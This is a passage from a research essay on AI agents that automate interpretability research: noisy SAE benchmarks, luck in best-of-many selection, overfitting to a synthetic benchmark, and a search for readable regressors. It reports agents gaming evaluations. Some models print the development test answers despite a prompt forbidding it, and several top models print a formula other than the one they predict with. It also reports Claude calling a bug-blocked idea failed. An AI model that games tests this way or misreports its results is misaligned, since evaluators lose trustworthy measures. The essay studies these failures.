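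A second experiment came closer to what an agent does in a loop, which is mostly to make small changes to a working design. It compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant with three random seeds, giving 12 SAEs, and evaluated them throughout training. He then split the variation in each metric into the parts due to the choice of variant, the training seed, and fluctuations during a single training run.

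Only 7 of the 34 metrics clearly separated the variants. For these, the choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation, which pure noise would produce less than once in a thousand trials. For TPP top-50, the choice of variant accounted for 5%.

Even seven is a generous count, because three of the metrics that passed measure reconstruction accuracy in slightly different ways. Those three are core metrics, as is a fourth, the share of dictionary entries that ever activate. The rest are sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ and RAVEL disentanglement. An agent that relied on the clearest signals would therefore mostly optimise reconstruction, although SAEBench was meant to measure more than that. All four core metrics consistently favoured the variant with the fewest nested dictionaries. But Karvonen and colleagues had found that Matryoshka SAEs are considerably better at separating concepts,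 despite slightly worse reconstruction.

The metrics also rank SAEs less consistently when the differences between them are small. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones, so a similar SAE's rank on one metric barely predicted its rank on another. Sparse probing at $k=1$ even had a correlation of −0.4 with sparse probing at $k=10$. With only four SAEs in each group, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that an agent's choice among similar designs would depend heavily on which metric its developers had picked.

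### How much of the winner's gain is luck

A short calculation shows what happens when an agent selects the best of many noisy scores. Suppose each variant's score is

$$s = q + e,$$

where $q$ is its quality and $e$ is noise. Quality here means only the score that the variant would average over many evaluations. Let both follow normal distributions, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, and let the noise be independent of quality. Write $\mu$ for the average quality of all the variants.

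The variance of the scores is $\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2$. The covariance between quality and score is $\sigma_q^2$, because the noise is unrelated to quality and adds nothing to it. For normal distributions, the expected quality at a given score lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance:

$$E[q-\mu \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\mu).$$

The winner is the variant with the highest score, so the same slope applies to it. Its expected true gain is its apparent gain multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality.

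On TPP top-50, the measured noise is 0.021. If the quality of the variants has a standard deviation of 0.01, a value assumed here for illustration, their scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01^2+0.021^2}\approx 0.0233$. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to beat the average variant by about 0.058. But quality accounts for only $0.0001/0.000541$, or 18%, of the variance, so the true gain is about 0.011 and the other 0.047 is luck.

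The assumed spread in quality barely changes the apparent gain but strongly affects the true gain. If all 100 variants were equally good, the winner would still appear to gain 0.053. The closest measured equivalent to the spread is the 5% share of variance that Chanin found for TPP top-50 among similar SAEs, though it is only a rough one because the other 95% includes training seeds and changes during training as well as evaluation noise. If quality accounted for 5% of the variance and the noise were still 0.021, the apparent gain would be 0.054 and the true gain 0.003. By contrast, with the noise of 0.003 measured on the Llama SAE and a quality spread of 0.01, about 92% of the apparent gain would be real.

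Scoring each variant several times and averaging the results reduces the noise, but then a fixed budget covers fewer variants. With 100 evaluations in total, and the same assumptions as in the main example, the options compare as follows:

| Variants | Evaluations of each | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
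| 10 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

Testing 20 variants five times each finds the best SAE on average, but the reported gain is less than half that of the first option. Anyone who judged a search by its reported score would choose the first option and end up with a worse SAE. Including training time strengthens the case for repeated evaluation. Chanin needed about three hours on one graphics processor to train each of his similar SAEs, but only 20 to 40 minutes to run a test such as TPP.

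In an autoresearch loop, a lucky score can also block later progress. The loop usually compares each new variant with the best score so far, without re-evaluating the old winner. Suppose luck added 0.047 to the current winner's score, as in the example, and the agent then finds a variant that is truly better by 0.02. The new variant will win only if luck adds at least 0.027 to its score, so the loop will discard it about nine times out of ten.

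### The search for better Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) met this problem in a much larger search, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They were building probes at Google DeepMind for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes worked on short prompts but often failed on prompts hundreds of thousands of tokens long, where the harmful request might take up only a few lines.

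The work included an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program. AlphaEvolve scores each version and gives the model the best ones as examples for writing new ones. The search started from an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the tokens in the prompt, and covered about 2,500 probe architectures.

The search score was the largest of five weighted error rates, so lower was better. These included missed attacks and false alarms on both short and long prompts. False alarms on ordinary short prompts had a weight of 200 and missed attacks a weight of 4, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on those prompts was as bad as missing 5% of attacks. A small change in how one trained probe treats harmless prompts can therefore move the whole score.

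The score improved sharply near the start. Kramár and colleagues believe this came from "climbing randomness", meaning that some random seeds happened to suit the particular balance of errors in the score. The test results later improved by less than one would expect from the search curve.

However, some of the improvement was real. On the final test, which used different weights, the average error fell from 3.53% for the attention probe to 2.53% for the last AlphaEvolve design. The largest change was on long prompts, where the attention probe missed 88% of attacks and the new design missed 5%. Both AlphaEvolve designs that the team tested were based on using the highest-scoring token instead of an average, so that harmless text could not dilute a short harmful request. The human researchers had also found this idea. Unlike a lucky seed, it explains why the probe should do better on long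 prompts.

However, the new design raised the false-alarm rate on ordinary long prompts from 0% to 1.7%, and it missed 11% of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 2.4% for the attention probe. The search score did not include jailbreaks. Because it included some of the long-prompt data that the team otherwise kept for evaluation, the improvement on long prompts was not measured entirely on held-out data. The new design and the attention probe were nearly tied on a set of standard classification tasks with another model, but those tasks did not involve the shift to very long prompts that had caused the trouble.

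Kramár and colleagues also estimated how much luck could affect the final comparison. They trained each architecture with 100 seeds, kept the probe with the lowest validation error and measured its test error. When they resampled this procedure, the AlphaEvolve design beat the attention probe more than 96% of the time, but it beat the team's best-studied human design only about half the time. The 2,500 attempts therefore produced a real improvement over the starting point, but not over what people had designed by hand.

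Picking the best of 100 seeds lowered the test error by a mean of 0.8 percentage points and a median of 0.3, but slightly raised it for one architecture. The typical probe of the best architecture had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a simple linear probe, and a difference this large is hard to attribute to seeds.

A lucky training seed differs somewhat from a lucky evaluation because it can produce a better probe, which the researchers can save and use. But it would be a mistake to credit the architecture, since training it again with another seed will probably produce an ordinary probe. In one of Karpathy's published runs, the last improvement that the agent kept was only a change of random seed.

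To reduce the noise, Kramár and colleagues trained each candidate with several seeds. Before running a real search, they also simulated a simplified one, which needed less compute, to see whether the noise was large enough to justify more evaluations. The simulation drew each program's true improvement and measurement error at random. It is essentially the calculation above, applied to a search that builds on its earlier winners.

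### Whether a noisy search is worth running

Claude's search for better SAEs led researchers to argue about how much of this work is noise. One side said that many of the gains reported from automated research are not real, because AI agents can try far more ideas than people can. The other side agreed that noise is common and that nobody should expect the gains to carry over to real language models without a separate check. But they thought a search that takes few resources is worthwhile even if 90% of its output is noise, as long as the rest contains a real insight or something in the output gives a researcher a new idea.

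The formula supports the sceptics' conclusion for metrics such as TPP top-50, but does not fully support their reasoning. Luck accounts for a share $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of the winner's apparent gain, regardless of the number of attempts. In the main example, this share is 82%. When the agent tries 5 variants, the apparent gain is 0.027 and the true gain is 0.005. When it tries 1,000, the gains are 0.075 and 0.014.

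More attempts make a false result look more convincing. The smallest reliable gap on TPP top-50 is 0.083, but that threshold is meant for comparing two SAEs chosen in advance. If the two are equally good, the new one has about a 0.3% chance of beating the old one by this much. If an agent tries 100 new SAEs, all as good as the old one, the best of them has about a 10% chance of clearing the threshold. A reader who sees only the winner cannot know which threshold to apply, because that depends on how many variants the agent tried.

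The formula also supports part of the reply. If luck accounts for 90% of the apparent gain and the noise is still 0.021, the top scorer among 100 variants would appear to beat the average by 0.056 and would truly beat it by about 0.006. As long as the noise is independent of quality, picking the top scorer does better on average than picking a variant at random.

However, confirming such a gain takes many evaluations. In the main example, the winner is truly 0.011 better than the average variant. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to evaluate each SAE nearly 60 times, for a total of almost 120 evaluations, which is more than the whole search used.

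The normal distribution may also understate what a search can find, because it makes very large improvements rare. Suppose that 99 variants are equally good and one is better by 0.10, about five times the noise. The better variant will get the top score about 98% of the time, but only about 8% of the time if its advantage is 0.02. A low-compute, noisy search is therefore a reasonable way to look for large improvements but a poor way to accumulate small ones. Chanin argues that progress on SAE architectures depends on such small improvements.

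All of this assumes that an SAE's long-run average score measures its quality. That assumption is wrong for the metrics that failed the test against known features, and repeating the evaluation does not help. At top-10, TPP had almost no correlation with dictionary quality, so an agent that removed all the noise from it would still do about as well as choosing at random. At top-500, SCR tended to give worse dictionaries higher scores, so reducing the noise would make an agent choose them more consistently.

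## Gains that hold only on the benchmark searched

A gain can appear in every repeat run and still not hold on other models. Suppose an agent finds that its SAE scores higher when one setting is 0.3. If the score rises with every random seed, the gain isn't luck. But 0.3 may be the right value only for the data in that benchmark, and rerunning with new seeds can't detect this. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), agents worked on Karpathy's training task, and the held-out score had this limitation because it was the average of two reruns with new seeds.

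### A benchmark with known features

Because SAEBench is too noisy to separate similar SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a synthetic model whose features they know exactly. The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features, each a direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. For every sample, a program decides which features are active and how strongly, then adds them up:

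$$h = \sum_i c_i d_i + b.$$

Here $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero when the feature is inactive, and $b$ is a constant offset.

The model includes several properties that make real activations hard to decompose. It has 21 features per dimension, so their directions overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Some features are active in 40% of samples and others in 0.05%, and about 34 are active in a typical sample. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 entries, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer entries than those models have features.

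The benchmark has two main ground-truth scores. To compute F1, the evaluation code matches each SAE entry to the true feature whose direction it most resembles and treats the entry as a detector for that feature. Precision $P$ is the share of the entry's activations in which the feature is really present. Recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances that the entry catches. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

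averaged over all entries. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) ignores when entries activate and compares directions. The code pairs each entry with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that fit best overall, and averages their cosine similarities.

Using both F1 and MCC prevents an easy exploit. An SAE could raise F1 by filling its dictionary with copies of one easily detected feature. But MCC pairs each feature only once, so most of the copies would be paired with features they don't resemble, and MCC would fall.

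The best design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested was a Matryoshka SAE. Decode Research's online documentation for *SynthSAEBench* lists an F1 of 0.879 and an MCC of 0.793 for this design, with standard deviations across seeds of only 0.0021 and 0.0006. With so little noise, the best of 100 equally good designs would beat their average F1 by only about 0.005. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, reaches an F1 of 0.974, but it learns from the correct answers, which no SAE sees during training.

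### Claude's search

In March 2026, Chanin gave the benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to improve the scores. Claude ran on a server in a simple autoresearch loop, in which a script repeated the same prompt each time Claude finished. The prompt told Claude to follow the instructions in a task file. Claude ended each round with a report that it could read in later rounds. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas in the task file.

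By the next morning, F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day it reached 0.97, about as good as logistic regression. The gain is more than 40 times the standard deviation across seeds. If a feature appears in 1,000 samples and precision equals recall, an F1 of 0.88 means 120 misses and 120 false alarms, and an F1 of 0.97 means 30 of each.

MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. To see how much higher it could go, Chanin trained a decoder of the same width on the true feature activations, as if the encoder were perfect, and got about 0.87. Claude had therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement possible for an SAE of this size.

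The final design combined five changes:

- Training starts with more active entries than the target and reduces the number steadily.
- The middle-sized nested dictionaries no longer adjust the entries of the smaller ones inside them, although the full dictionary still does.
- The SAE sorts its entries by how often they activate before forming the nested dictionaries.
- Samples that the SAE reconstructs badly count slightly more in training.
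- The encoder makes a second pass over each activation.

The first two were already options in Chanin's code. Claude came up with the extra weight on badly reconstructed samples and the second pass by itself, after finding relevant papers online. This impressed Chanin, but he found Claude too confident in its conclusions. In one round, a bug stopped the experiment from testing the idea at all, and Claude reported that the idea had failed. Claude also tended to keep building on the first things that worked until he pushed it to try something different.

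### How the second pass works

An ordinary SAE calculates all its coefficients at once:

$$z_0 = \text{TopK}(Wh + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $W$ is the encoder's matrix, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is an offset, and TopK keeps the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes this as a fast approximation to a harder problem, which is to find the sparse coefficients that best reconstruct each activation. Older algorithms solve that problem by repeated correction. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun published LISTA, a network that learns to approximate such an algorithm in a few steps. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), an SAE is equivalent to LISTA with a single layer, apart from a change in the training objective.

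Claude turned this idea into an SAE encoder. In outline, the encoder subtracts its first reconstruction from the activation, encodes what remains, and adds 0.3 of the result to the first coefficients:

$$z_1 = \text{TopK}\big(z_0 + 0.3\,W(h - Dz_0)\big).$$

Suppose features A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and only A is active, with strength 10. For simplicity, assume the encoder measures how far the activation points along each direction. The first pass gives A a coefficient of 10 and B a false coefficient of 3, so the reconstruction contains three units too much of B's direction. The second pass reduces B's coefficient by 0.9, to 2.1, and A's by only 0.27, to 9.73. B is now more likely to drop out when TopK keeps only the largest coefficients.

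Another researcher had already set Claude agents to work on the same benchmark, and the agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different correction. For each active entry, their method checks whether removing it would make the reconstruction worse. In the example, removing B would improve the reconstruction, so the method deletes B at once. The resulting SAE beats logistic regression, which scores each feature separately and so cannot take into account that A already explains the signal for B.

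Both searches therefore ended up removing false signals from the first pass, which is some evidence that the idea exploits a general property of overlapping directions. But both used the same synthetic model, so their agreement cannot show that the idea works on language models.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

A single correction worked best in real training, although further passes would bring the coefficients in the two-feature example closer to 10 and 0. When Chanin and Claude used more than three passes, let the SAE learn the step size, or gave each pass its own encoder weights, the SAE explained more of the variance in the activations, but its entries seemed to track the true features less well. This problem does not arise in the two-feature example because the dictionary there is fixed and correct. An SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together, and a more powerful encoder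 can reconstruct an activation well from the wrong directions.

Here researchers could see the proxy, reconstruction, improve while the features got worse. On a language model, they would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

Matching pursuit, a more extreme form of repeated correction, shows the same effect with precise figures. It picks the entry that points most strongly towards the activation, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats this on what is left until it has chosen enough entries. Decode Research gives these averages for SAEs with 25 active entries per sample:

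| SAE | Variance explained | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.835 | 0.446 | 0.693 |
| BatchTopK (a standard design) | 0.792 | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| Plain, with a penalty on coefficient size | 0.765 | 0.556 | 0.604 |

An agent that saw only variance explained would choose the design with the lowest F1. Reconstruction is still somewhat informative, since the plain SAE ranks last on it and also has the lowest MCC. But among the top three designs, better reconstruction goes with worse features.

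To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more. As overlap increased, the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, while matching pursuit reconstructed them better even though its F1 and MCC fell. When directions overlap heavily, the part of an activation not yet reconstructed points slightly along many unrelated directions, and matching pursuit can use these to reconstruct it.

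Claude could avoid this trap because its search score included the true features. An agent working with reconstruction error alone would have had reason to keep the extra passes. But researchers want better SAEs for language models, and a score based on one synthetic model's true features is only a proxy for that.

### The attempt to carry the gains over to language models

Chanin then tried Claude's changes on language models and evaluated them with SAEBench. The second pass with a step of 0.3 seemed to break the SAE. With smaller steps he could not tell any effect from noise, and the metrics often conflicted, for example when TPP rose while SCR fell. He thinks sorting entries by frequency almost certainly helps, but proving it would require training many more SAEs. Testing one change properly, with several seeds and several levels of sparsity, can easily cost more than $1,000. He suspects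 that many of the high scores come from Claude fitting this particular synthetic model too closely.

One hypothesis, based on the formula, is that 0.3 failed because the best step size depends on how much the directions overlap, and Claude tuned it on a synthetic model where they overlap little. Most directions in that model are close to perpendicular, so the second pass corrects each coefficient almost independently and removes roughly 30% of its error. If a language model's SAE instead had 20 active entries, each with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to all the others, and every coefficient were too high by 1, each entry would get a correction for its own error and half a correction for each of the other 19. The total correction would be $0.3 \times (1 + 19 \times 0.5) = 3.15$, which would leave every coefficient too low by 2.15. A step of 0.1 would leave them too low by only 0.05.

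The closest later evidence concerns matching pursuit, not Claude's encoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that on Gemma-2-2B, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations better than ordinary SAEs but do worse on sparse probing and take much longer to train. Its review of this work concludes that the benefit of repeated correction depends on the task. The synthetic benchmark had therefore correctly indicated a problem with matching pursuit. It had also matched earlier results from language models, such as the strength of Matryoshka SAEs despite their mediocre reconstruction. But these are large differences between designs that people hadn't tuned to this benchmark, so they don't show that the smaller changes an agent finds by tuning will carry over.

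Another option is to let the agent search on language models from the start. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes such a task, and an improvement must hold on two families of language models. This should rule out a step size that works on only one family. But testing on more models doesn't help if the metric has the same flaw on all of them. The task's main objective is to reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, and matching pursuit scores best on that measure on SynthSAEBench-16k. The task also requires that the SAE preserve the language model's behaviour and use more than a small fixed set of its features, but neither condition checks whether the features are right.

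### Pando: a search that gained less

An automated search in April 2026 produced a smaller gain, and most of it carried over. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of ten named fields. In the car-purchase scenario, a model might output yes only if the car does 32 miles per gallon or less. The other scenarios involve choosing films and spotting policy violations.

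Interpretability tools can look useful for finding a model's rule even when simply asking the model would have revealed it. Zhong and colleagues controlled for this by training a third of the models to explain their rule correctly, a third to give a confident but false explanation, and a third to give none.

An interpretability agent, GPT-5.1, receives ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then writes a proposed rule for how the model decides. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of the model's decisions on those inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly.

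For models trained without explanations, the ten examples alone gave 75.0%. The best single method, relevance patching (RelP), reached 79.7%. It traces the answer back through the network to estimate how much each field contributed. SAE features gave 74.9%, no better than the examples alone. In the car-purchase scenario, the labels of these features almost never mentioned the ten fields, so they gave GPT-5.1 almost no information about which fields the model used to decide.

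Zhong and colleagues then had a research agent, Claude Code, improve the interpretability agent. It tried 78 variants over about 25.5 hours, for roughly $600. Its scores came only from car-purchase models that gave no explanations. A quick test on four models was too noisy, as the same code scored 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on another. The research agent switched on its own to a slower test on 40 models.

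The table below gives the final accuracy with 90% confidence intervals. "Gradients", a simpler method than RelP, measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each field.

| Models | Gradients | RelP | Agent's final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car purchase, used in the search | 76.8% ± 3.9 | 80.7% ± 3.7 | 82.7% ± 3.3 |
| The other two scenarios | 78.4% ± 2.7 | 79.2% ± 2.5 | 80.6% ± 2.5 |
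| False explanations, all scenarios | 77.6% ± 2.2 | 78.7% ± 2.1 | 79.5% ± 2.1 |

The final version scored 2.1 points lower on the other scenarios than on car purchase, but RelP, which nobody had tuned on cars, also scored 1.5 points lower. The final version's lead over RelP, which is the fairer comparison, shrank from 2.0 points to 1.4. All these differences are smaller than the intervals, so the search may have produced no gain over RelP, or its gain may have carried over in full to the other scenarios. The intervals are wide mainly because accuracy ranges from about 97% for one-field rules to 60% for four-field rules. Since each method was tested on the same models, an interval for the difference between two methods would probably be narrower.

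The agent had little room to improve because ten examples often don't contain enough information to determine a rule with several fields and thresholds, whatever the tool shows. None of the standard methods got above 61% on four-field rules. The agent tried and discarded SAE features, attention weights, hidden states and probes. Its most useful changes were to switch to RelP, to list simple candidate rules that fit the examples, and to tell GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule and check it against every example. None of these changes is specific to cars, which helps explain why most of the gain remained when the scenario changed.

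However, the other scenarios were similar, with the same base model, number of fields and kind of rule. "Start simple" is good advice when no rule uses more than four fields, but it can do harm even then. In one published example, the true rule used three fields and GPT-5.1 stopped at two, although its list of candidate rules included one about the missing field.

Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information its output adds about the answer, beyond what the examples, the model's explanation and the new input already provide. A tool that adds no information therefore can't raise the best possible accuracy, but GPT-5.1 is not a perfect reasoner, so its own accuracy can still rise if it makes better use of the ten examples. A program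 that tried 200,000 random decision trees and took a vote among those that fitted the examples reached 77.1% without any access to the model's internals, two points more than GPT-5.1 scored with the examples alone. The agent's list of candidate rules works in a similar way. Such an improvement can carry over perfectly to new scenarios without being an improvement in interpretability.

### What decides whether a gain transfers

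The breadth of the benchmark probably matters most. Pando's slower test covered 40 models, each with its own randomly drawn rule, so a trick that suited one rule would barely have moved the average. SynthSAEBench-16k is a single model with fixed directions and frequencies, so a change that suits those gets its full benefit in the score. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the model's settings, the overall pattern held, with Matryoshka SAEs generally having the best features and matching pursuit the best reconstruction. The one exception was the plain SAE, which has by far the lowest MCC of the tested designs on the standard model but had the highest when feature strengths varied more from sample to sample. An agent searching only on the standard model would have dropped the plain design early.

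The length of the search explains less of the contrast. An SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on this benchmark, so if Claude trained one at a time, it could have tried at most 96 a day, close to Pando's 78 variants. Kramár and colleagues' search covered some 2,500 probe designs and still produced one that clearly beat its starting point on the final test.

In principle, a longer search gives an agent more chances to fit the test data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) offers an explanation of why research agents often don't. However many scores an agent has seen, the strategy it ends up with is usually short: an architecture, an optimiser, a schedule and a few other choices. A standard statistical bound shows why short strategies are safer. There are at most $2^k$ strategies that fit into $k$ bits. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy of every one of them on $n$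 test examples is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. For 10,000 examples, this is about 6 percentage points at 100 bits and 19 points at 1,000 bits. The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and steered them towards using it. A strategy that stores the answers takes many more bits to write down, so the bound no longer offers much protection.

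Claude's SAE is also easy to describe in a few lines, and the bound suggests it should work on fresh samples from the same synthetic model. But the bound assumes new data come from the same source as the test data, so it doesn't cover a language model, where the features may overlap in other ways or may not be directions at all. The instruction "use a step of 0.3" takes very few bits, but it still seemed to fail on a language model.

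The agents also had very different amounts of freedom. Claude could change the SAE's architecture, training objective and schedule, so it could adapt all three to one set of features. The agent in Pando could change which measurements GPT-5.1 received and how the prompt presented them, but not the models. When it proposed altering the inputs to see how a model would react, Zhong and colleagues told it this was against the rules. Such experiments are a normal part of interpretability research, so the restriction may have ruled out useful discoveries as well as ways to fit the benchmark.

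The two searches differ in breadth, freedom and room for improvement, so we cannot tell from them how much each factor contributes. Rerunning Claude's SAE search with the architecture fixed would help isolate the effect of freedom. To test breadth, Chanin plans to use a suite of synthetic models with different properties, and another researcher suggested having a second Claude look for settings where the new SAE fails.

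## Models that print answers for the grader

Claude's SAE design may have fitted one synthetic model too closely, but it raised the score by finding that model's features more accurately. In Singh and colleagues' search for readable prediction models, some agents instead built models that printed the answers to the test questions. A less obvious problem is that several of the best models print one formula but use another to predict.

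### Scoring a model by its printout

The agents built regressors, which are programs that learn to predict a number, such as a house price, from the other columns of a table. Printing a regressor in Python produces a short description whose content the programmer chooses. For each test, the evaluation code fits the regressor to artificial data and gives the printout to a language model, GPT-4o in most runs. The language model has to answer a question about the regressor's behaviour without running it. The interpretability score is the share of tests that the language model passes.

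One published printout has the heading "Ridge Regression" and gives this equation:

$$y = 1.9688\,x_0 + 0.5194\,x_1 + 1.5351\,x_2 - 0.1190.$$

It also lists $x_3$ as a feature with no effect. Ridge regression fits a linear formula and uses a penalty to keep the coefficients small, so the equation ought to be the whole model. The reader could then answer the usual kinds of question by arithmetic:

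- What does the model predict for $x_0=1$, $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$? The answer is $1.9688+1.0388+1.5351-0.1190=4.42$.
- How much does the prediction change if $x_0$ rises by one? By 1.97.
- If $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, which value of $x_0$ gives a prediction of 6? The answer is $(6-2.4549)/1.9688=1.80$.

Across all the models, GPT-4o named the most important feature 97% of the time. It correctly predicted the output only 24% of the time when twelve features all contributed to it, and passed a test comparing two complicated inputs only 13% of the time. Most of the room for improvement was therefore in questions that need long calculations, which an agent can make easier by building models with fewer terms.

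### The search and its two sets of tests

The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.3, each at several effort settings. Over ten runs they tried 716 models. The agents received an accuracy score as well as a readability score, because a model that always predicts 5 is perfectly readable but useless. The accuracy score depended on how a model ranked against others on 65 public data sets. The agents looked for models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other model beats on both scores.

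Many of the improvements came from limits that the agents built into their models. One model is a decision tree with only four possible outputs, and another uses at most eight features. By contrast, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a standard readable model that learns a separate curve for each feature, prints more text as the data grow. Claude designed SmartAdditive, a model of the same general type, to print less. It passed 69% of the held-out tests, while the EBM passed 49%.

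The search score came from 43 development tests. After the search, Singh and colleagues scored the models on 157 new ones, which covered the same six kinds of question with different data, numbers and wording. For instance, some used irregular inputs instead of round numbers.

The two sets differ in difficulty. Readers passed the development test on finding irrelevant features 87% of the time, but passed the held-out tests on finding the single feature with no effect only 7% of the time. A lower held-out score therefore does not prove gaming. The suspicious models are those whose scores fell much further than other models' scores did.

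### Answers written into the text

Some models did fall much further, most notably those that Codex built at its highest effort setting. Singh and colleagues read these models' printouts and found that many contained answers to the development tests.

The prompt had forbidden this, but the agents could see the questions and expected answers in plain text. A technical barrier might not have stopped them from trying either. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every coding model it tested tried to game its reward, even in an environment that the researchers had hardened against gaming.

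A model can print test answers without printing anything false. Suppose a development test always requires the prediction at $x_0=1.7$, $x_1=0.8$. The agent can write code that calculates the model's own prediction at that point and adds it to the printout. GPT-4o then copies the number and passes. Anyone who checked the number against the model would find it correct, but it gives no information about predictions for other inputs, so it doesn't help GPT-4o on a new test that uses $x_0=1.4$.

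Researchers met a similar problem before agents were involved. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes two situations in which a reader's success at predicting the model's output is not evidence of a good explanation. Either the reader could have guessed the output from the input alone, or the explanation restates the output. To adjust for explanations that restate the output, the paper's method sorts cases by whether the reader can name the output from the explanation alone. It measures how much the explanation improves the reader's accuracy within each group, then averages the two improvements.

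*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions how averaging solves the problem of trivial explanations that give away the answer. In a made-up example, one method prints the answer in half of the cases, which raises accuracy there from 50% to 100%, and prints nothing useful in the other half. Its adjusted score is the average of 50 and 0, or 25 points. Another method never prints the answer itself and raises accuracy from 50% to 70% in both groups, but scores only 20 points.

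Testing on new cases is a more direct remedy. In *ConSim* (2025), the reader sees some inputs with the model's predictions, then has to predict the model's outputs for different inputs. Singh and colleagues' held-out tests use the same idea, although any held-out test becomes less reliable if agents keep getting feedback from it. In programming tasks, however, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests improved detection only minimally, whereas an LLM judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases.

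Singh and colleagues argue that most models did generalise. After they excluded the region that contained the suspected gaming, the development and held-out scores of the remaining 228 models, across four runs, had a correlation of 0.65. But removing the models with the largest gaps between the two scores would raise the correlation even if no model had recited anything. A correlation of 0.65 also means that development scores account for only about 42% of the variation in held-out scores.

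The correlation is also least useful for choosing the best model. The model with the highest development score, which is the one an autoresearch loop picks, is more likely than average to recite answers, and the correlation describes only the models left after someone has identified and removed the ones that do.

### A second predictor behind the equation

The "Ridge Regression" printout above actually comes from HingeEBM, a two-part model that Claude designed. The first part uses hinge terms such as $\max(0, x-t)$, which stay at zero up to a point $t$, called a knot, and then rise in a straight line, so the slope can change at the knot. The second part is an EBM that learns to correct the first part's errors. HingeEBM predicts by adding the two parts, but its printout leaves out the EBM and simplifies the hinges.

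Singh and colleagues generated the data for this example themselves, so they knew the true rule:

$$y = 2x_0 + 0.5x_1 + f(x_2) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $f(x_2) = 0.3x_2 + 1.2\max(0,x_2)$, so the slope is 1.5 when $x_2$ is positive and 0.3 when it is negative. To get a simple equation, the printing code treats the hinge, $\max(0,x_2)$, as if it were always active and adds the coefficients 0.3 and 1.2, which gives $1.5x_2$. Both versions give 3 at $x_2=2$, but at $x_2=-2$ the real contribution is −0.6 and the simplified one is −3.

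The slope in the printout is 1.5351, which Singh and colleagues describe as an approximation of the average effect of $x_2$. But if $x_2$ is positive as often as it is negative, the average slope is about 0.9. The printed slope is close to the slope for positive values and about five times the slope for negative values.

For $x_0=1$, $x_1=2$ and $x_2=-2$, a reader who uses the printed equation correctly gets −0.18, but the true rule gives 2.40. Singh and colleagues report that the hidden EBM captures the change in slope, so the model's actual prediction should be much closer to 2.40.

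SmartAdditive does much better on the same data. It prints a single coefficient for a feature only if the feature matters enough and a straight line explains more than 90% of the variation in its curve. Otherwise it prints a table of values. For $x_2$ it prints the table, and the same input gives $1.8974+0.7948+0.5368-0.9201=2.31$. This printout also has the heading "Ridge Regression", although the model is a smoothed sum of 200 decision trees with one split each. The heading is false in both printouts, though its familiarity may help a language model use the coefficients.

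Singh and colleagues looked closely at ten of the best models and found that eight optimised their display separately from the predictor. In some, such as SmartAdditive, this mostly affects the format. Others leave out a whole component. A model called RidgeRFResid predicts with

$$\hat y = \hat y_{\text{Ridge}}(x) + 0.6\,\hat y_{\text{RF}}(x),$$

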